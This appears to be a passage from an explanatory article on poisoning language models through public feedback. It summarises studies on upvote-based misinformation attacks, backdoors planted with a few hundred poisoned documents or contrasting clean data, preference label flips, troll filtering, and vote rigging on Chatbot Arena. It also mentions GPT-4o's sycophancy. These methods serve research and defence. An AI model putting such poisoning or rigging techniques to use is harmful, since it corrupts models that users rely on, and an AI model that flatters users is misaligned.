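The theorem assumes that the attacker cares only about the error and the chance of acceptance. If the program pays every account whose report it accepts, an attacker with 99 accounts collects 99 payments, so opening more accounts is still profitable even though the estimate gets no worse.

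Choosing the best threshold also requires knowing how much the attacker values acceptance. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) studies a program that has to learn this over many rounds, and counts the program's losses while it learns.

If the attacker is purely hostile, the protection disappears, as the last row of the table shows. The rule that resists sybils is then especially fragile, because a single absurd report makes the program reject everything, even if the other 99 of 100 accounts are honest. A median would barely move. The program could make this attack expensive by requiring a deposit that accounts lose when it rejects their reports. But honest accounts would lose their deposits too, because the program can't identify which accounts lied.

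## What happens to language models trained or ranked on public feedback?

A chatbot with millions of users receives feedback from honest, self-interested and hostile people, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The developer can store each click with the question and the answer, then train the model to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

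Two common training methods use such data directly. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) takes single answers marked good or bad. DPO (direct preference optimisation) takes pairs of answers, one of which somebody preferred. If r is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability, DPO minimises

−log σ(b × (r of the preferred answer − r of the rejected answer))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and b sets how strongly each comparison counts. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other one, whoever preferred it and for whatever reason.

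*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI as a provider that periodically updates its models with users' feedback. It refers to the company's April 2025 post about GPT-4o, which had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. Sycophancy can arise without an attacker, since honest users may upvote flattery.

Providers have good reason to want this feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to repair faulty answers with and without a user's complaint. On real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for a large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for a small one. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, a strong model asked to compare the two revisions chose that one only 34 per cent of the time for the large model's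 revisions and 54 per cent for the small one's. Human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated scoring of the real conversations, though they agreed well with it on artificial errors, where the pattern was similar but milder. A filter that relies on a model's judgement over the user's may therefore discard some of the most useful feedback.

### What an ordinary user can teach a model

Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who, like any ordinary user, can choose questions and rate answers but can't write the model's answers. The attacker words a request so that the model sometimes gives a normal answer and sometimes a false one, then upvotes the false one when it appears. This works best when the two answers are about equally likely, because the attacker can't upvote a false answer that the model never gives, and the model has little left to learn if it always gives it. The two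 models in the study, each with about 7 billion parameters, gave the attacker's preferred answer 47 and 68 per cent of the time.

The researchers first let the attacker write training examples directly, which no ordinary user could do, to find an upper limit on the attack's effect. With 200 false examples among 2,000, the model chose the false statement in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93 per cent of open answers.

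An attacker with ordinary rights achieved less. The table again shows results for 200 false examples among 2,000, except where it gives other numbers.

| What the attacker promotes | Multiple-choice questions with two options | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | False option chosen 5% of the time before, 65% after | Little or no effect, even with 2,000 false examples in 5,000 |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Little or no effect, even with 2,000 false examples in 5,000 |
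| Insecure computer code | 53% after | 60% after |

Random guessing would pick the false option half the time, so 65 per cent is stronger evidence that the model has lost the correct information than that it has firmly learned the false claim. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were false, the model repeated the falsehood in 16 per cent of open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code attack works better because the model can already write both secure and insecure versions of the program, so the attack only has to change which one it tends to write.

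The attack's success also depends on the training method. With DPO, the corresponding figures for the made-up animal were only 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions, relative to the model before training, and 5 per cent for open answers. But the attacks barely changed scores on a general knowledge test, so a developer who relied on such tests would not notice them.

These experiments did not track identities, so all 200 upvotes could have come from one account. If the provider used at most five ratings from each account, the attacker would need 40 accounts, but the researchers did not test such a limit.

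### Does the number of false examples matter, or their share?

A few hundred false ratings are a tiny share of what a large provider collects. Large systems are therefore fairly safe if an attack's success depends on the share of ratings that are false, but not if it depends on the number of false ratings.

The evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data is strongest for *backdoors*, which change a model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger,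 while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models learned this even though they read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which reduced the poisoned share of their training data from 0.0035 per cent to 0.00016 per cent.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to plant a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. That number rose, however, when many of the poisoned examples fell in the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that poisoned examples have to appear in a certain number of separate steps.

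This differs from the earlier results, in which the harm grew with β, the adversarial fraction, because here the honest data may not cover the attacker's target. In the marketplace, true reports about a merchant offset false reports about the same merchant. But if only the attacker's documents contain the trigger, the attacker controls all the data about it, however much other text the developer adds.

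Adding clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and training on 20 times as many of them produced German in at most 4 per cent of answers.

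The effect doesn't require hidden signals of this kind. In another experiment, the poison was 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received an obsolete one. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received modern names raised the share of answers to Michael that sounded as if a 19th-century person had written them from 8 to 72 per cent.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between examples. If every example has both the trigger and the odd behaviour, nothing in the data links the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task in general. Adding similar examples with neither provides that link. A developer who tests a suspicious batch on its own may therefore find it harmless, even though it creates a backdoor when combined with the rest of the data. The attack fails below a minimum number of poisoned examples.

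Developers usually train a model further before they release it, which might undo the damage. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors, but they didn't test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines planted public discussions that favour one of two named things, which is closer to ordinary opinion manipulation. When these discussions made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, they raised a small model's preference for the promoted thing by 18.6 percentage points. After training to follow instructions, the small model kept about 40 per cent of this kind of shift, but models with 709 million or more parameters kept less than 15 per cent.

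Cutting the amount of propaganda to a hundredth reduced the small model's shift before instruction training from 18.6 points to 3. The number of propaganda documents and their share of the training data fell together, so this result doesn't show which one matters. None of these experiments recorded who wrote each document, and one person can publish 250 pages on the open web under 250 different names.

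### Flipped preferences

An annotator who picks the worse of two answers adds no new text, so they can't plant a trigger. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how many of these flipped choices an attacker needs. They study DPO for *log-linear* models, which describe each answer by a fixed list of features and learn only each feature's weight.

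Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred answer and those of the rejected one. A true label pushes the weights in direction v with strength b(1 − σ), where σ is the probability the model currently gives that label. If an attacker flips the label, it pushes them in the opposite direction with strength bσ. The two updates differ by bv, whatever the model has learned so far, so the attacker can work out the effect of every flip before training begins.

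This gives a lower limit on the number of flips an attacker needs to make the model end up with particular weights. At those weights, the true labels still push the model away with some total force G. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so v has length at most 2 and one flip can cancel at most 2b of this force. The attacker therefore needs at least G/(2b) flips to reach the target weights exactly. If b = 1 and each comparison adds 0.3 to G, the minimum is 1,500 flips for 10,000 comparisons and 15,000 flips for 100,000.

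Here the attacker's share of the comparisons matters, because each new honest comparison makes the attack harder. The exception is a target that differs from the honest result only where honest data have no effect, as with a trigger. The lower limit can also certify that no attack with a given number of flips can reach a given target. Finding the smallest set of flips that reaches the target is NP-hard in general, but the paper gives faster approximate methods.

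The same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), then designed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It gives each comparison a score, b times the length of v, which is the most that flipping the label could change the training. The score is the same whichever answer the label favours, so an attacker can't change it by flipping the label. If at most q labels are false, the defence deletes the q comparisons with the highest scores, without trying to work out which labels are false. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

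For n comparisons, they prove that the average push on the weights differs from the honest one by at most

(bias from deleting true comparisons) + qδ/(n − q)

where δ is the highest score left. The second term is the harm that remaining false labels can do. The first can be large. If we bound it using only the scores, the total is always at least as large as the simplest bound for DPO without any defence, which is the sum of the q highest scores divided by n. The theorem therefore shows an advantage only if the deleted comparisons would have pushed the model in roughly the same direction as the others.

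The defence worked well in an experiment where the attacker flipped the highest-scoring 30 per cent of 160,000 labels. Without the defence, the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions) from a model trained on true labels was 0.155. Deleting those comparisons reduced it to 0.018. The defence helped much less when the attacker chose flips to reach a particular target. With a penalty for moving far from the starting model, the divergence was 0.130 without deletion and 0.118 with it. When few labels are false, the defence can do more harm than the attack.

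The proof covers only log-linear models, not the neural networks that providers use, and it fails if q is too low. Neither paper's method tracks identities, but a provider that did could calculate a value for q. For example, if the attacker has at most 20 accounts and the provider uses at most 50 comparisons from each, the attacker can supply at most 1,000 false labels.

### Filtering users as well as messages

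Ju and colleagues at Meta did track identities. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, tests classifiers of unsafe messages. Each simulated user had about ten messages, and half of the users were trolls. To find suspicious labels, they trained models on part of the data and compared the models' predictions with the labels in the rest. They then removed the suspicious labels, the users who had too many of them, or both.

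The table shows the classifier's error rate for trolls who behave in different ways. With no trolls at all, it was 4 per cent.

| Training data | Trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time | Trolls label everything safe | Trolls send only subtly unsafe messages and label them safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Suspicious examples removed | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Suspicious users removed | 23% | 20% | 38% |
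| Both removed | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| All troll data removed, using the true answers | 8% | 6% | 5% |

In the first two cases, combining the two filters brings the error close to what it would be with perfect knowledge of the trolls. In the last case, combining them makes the error worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because no honest user sends such messages with correct labels, so the filter's own model has no correct examples to learn from. Similarly, honest data can't correct a backdoor if they never contain the trigger.

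They also tested their methods on conversations from the public release of BlenderBot 3, Meta's chatbot. Crowdworkers had judged 31 per cent of people's messages in this data to be of poor quality. Three crowdworkers each rated 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the researchers checked how well an existing safety classifier picked out the bad ones. The classifier did better when they combined each message's score with the average score of the same person's other messages. The test was small, and it measured only how well the method found bad messages, not whether removing them improved the chatbot.

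Meta then trained a new model on the public's conversations. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues describe a dataset of 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from American adults who agreed to share them. About 30 per cent of participants held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. The researchers combined users' feedback with crowdworkers' ratings and trained the model to produce the good responses and avoid the bad ones. Evaluators rated 94.4 per cent of the new model's responses as good, compared with 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3.

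Meta also released a version of the data that excludes every conversation in which the person triggered a safety classifier even once. This resembles removing a user, except that the same person can start a new conversation with a clean record.

This is good evidence that a developer can learn from a public that includes many trolls, especially if it pays other people to check the feedback. But Xu and colleagues don't prove a limit on the harm a determined attacker could do, and trolls who want to provoke a chatbot may be much easier to spot than someone who studies its filters. Commercial providers may have private safeguards, as Hillel and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't tell whether any provider uses a method with a proved guarantee.

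### Rigging a public leaderboard

Public votes also determine how people compare models. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote. It then fits a score R to every model so that the probability of model i beating model j is

1/(1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/s))

where s is a constant that sets the scale.

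Hiding the models' names is meant to prevent favouritism, but it is easy to get around. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could recognise a chosen model with more than 95 per cent accuracy from the words in its answers to selected prompts. An attacker can then vote for that model whenever it appears. The researchers used 1.7 million past votes to simulate how much effort this would take.

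| Change in rank | Votes | Prompts the attacker must enter |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker submits far more prompts than votes because the chosen model rarely appears. Low-ranked models are easier to move because they have received fewer votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can raise a model's ranking by also voting on prompts where that model doesn't appear. The site fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can affect a third. If the attacker's model has often beaten model Y, a vote for Y over some other model raises Y's score and makes those earlier wins count for more. In simulations with 20,000 new votes, this strategy raised a model by about ten places, compared with four for an attacker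 who voted only when that model appeared. The model rose five or six places even if it never appeared. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a ranking. They count every prompt as a vote, so their figures should be compared with the last column of the table.

Without defences, the simpler attack would cost about 440 dollars, mostly to train the classifier. The leaderboard study describes several ways to raise this cost. If the site required a login and allowed each account 100 prompts, moving from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts. The site could also ignore repeated prompts, which would force the attacker to train a new classifier for each prompt. At an estimated 2.20 dollars per prompt, the same attack would cost about 450,000 dollars. But an attacker may not need to pay this, because Min and colleagues trained a single classifier that could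 tell which of 25 models had written an answer. It was right about 79 per cent of the time, even for prompts it had never seen.

Both studies also tested ways to detect false votes:

- *Blocking repetitive voters.* Some attackers abstain whenever their model doesn't appear. Suspending accounts that made the same choice many times in a row removed 80 per cent of such an attacker's gain. The attacker can avoid suspension by voting at random instead.
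- *Looking for unusual voters.* The site can test whether an account's votes fit the usual pattern. This catches attackers who vote at random, but not those who follow the public ranking whenever their own model is absent. Against one version of Min and colleagues' strategy, the test's accuracy fell to 20 per cent once a fifth of the attacker's votes were ordinary ones, which cost the attacker less than 15 per cent of the gain.
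- *Publishing a slightly false ranking.* An attacker who copies its errors gives itself away. The more errors the site adds, the better this works, and the less useful the ranking is to everyone else.
- *Discarding surprising votes.* The site can ignore a vote against a model that past results strongly favour. When Min and colleagues discarded votes against any model with more than a 70 per cent chance of winning, their strategies still gained six or seven places. The filter also discards honest votes, since a model with a 75 per cent chance of winning should lose a quarter of the time.

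The first two defences track accounts, so an attacker can weaken them by spreading votes over more accounts. Discarding surprising votes avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on who voted.

When the leaderboard study appeared in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already used bot protection, limits on how often people could vote, and detection of malicious users. Its operators were adding logins and more bot checks, and knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The test for unusual voters has a statistical guarantee only for honest users, about 1 per cent of whom it wrongly flags if their votes follow the expected pattern. The study does not prove a limit on how far an attacker can move a model in the ranking.

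Such a limit would be hard to obtain, since everyone has to see the same ranking. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter can protect people who share a recommendation, but only if it later receives information about how good the recommendation was. When two people disagree about which chatbot gave the better answer, the site's only further evidence is more votes.
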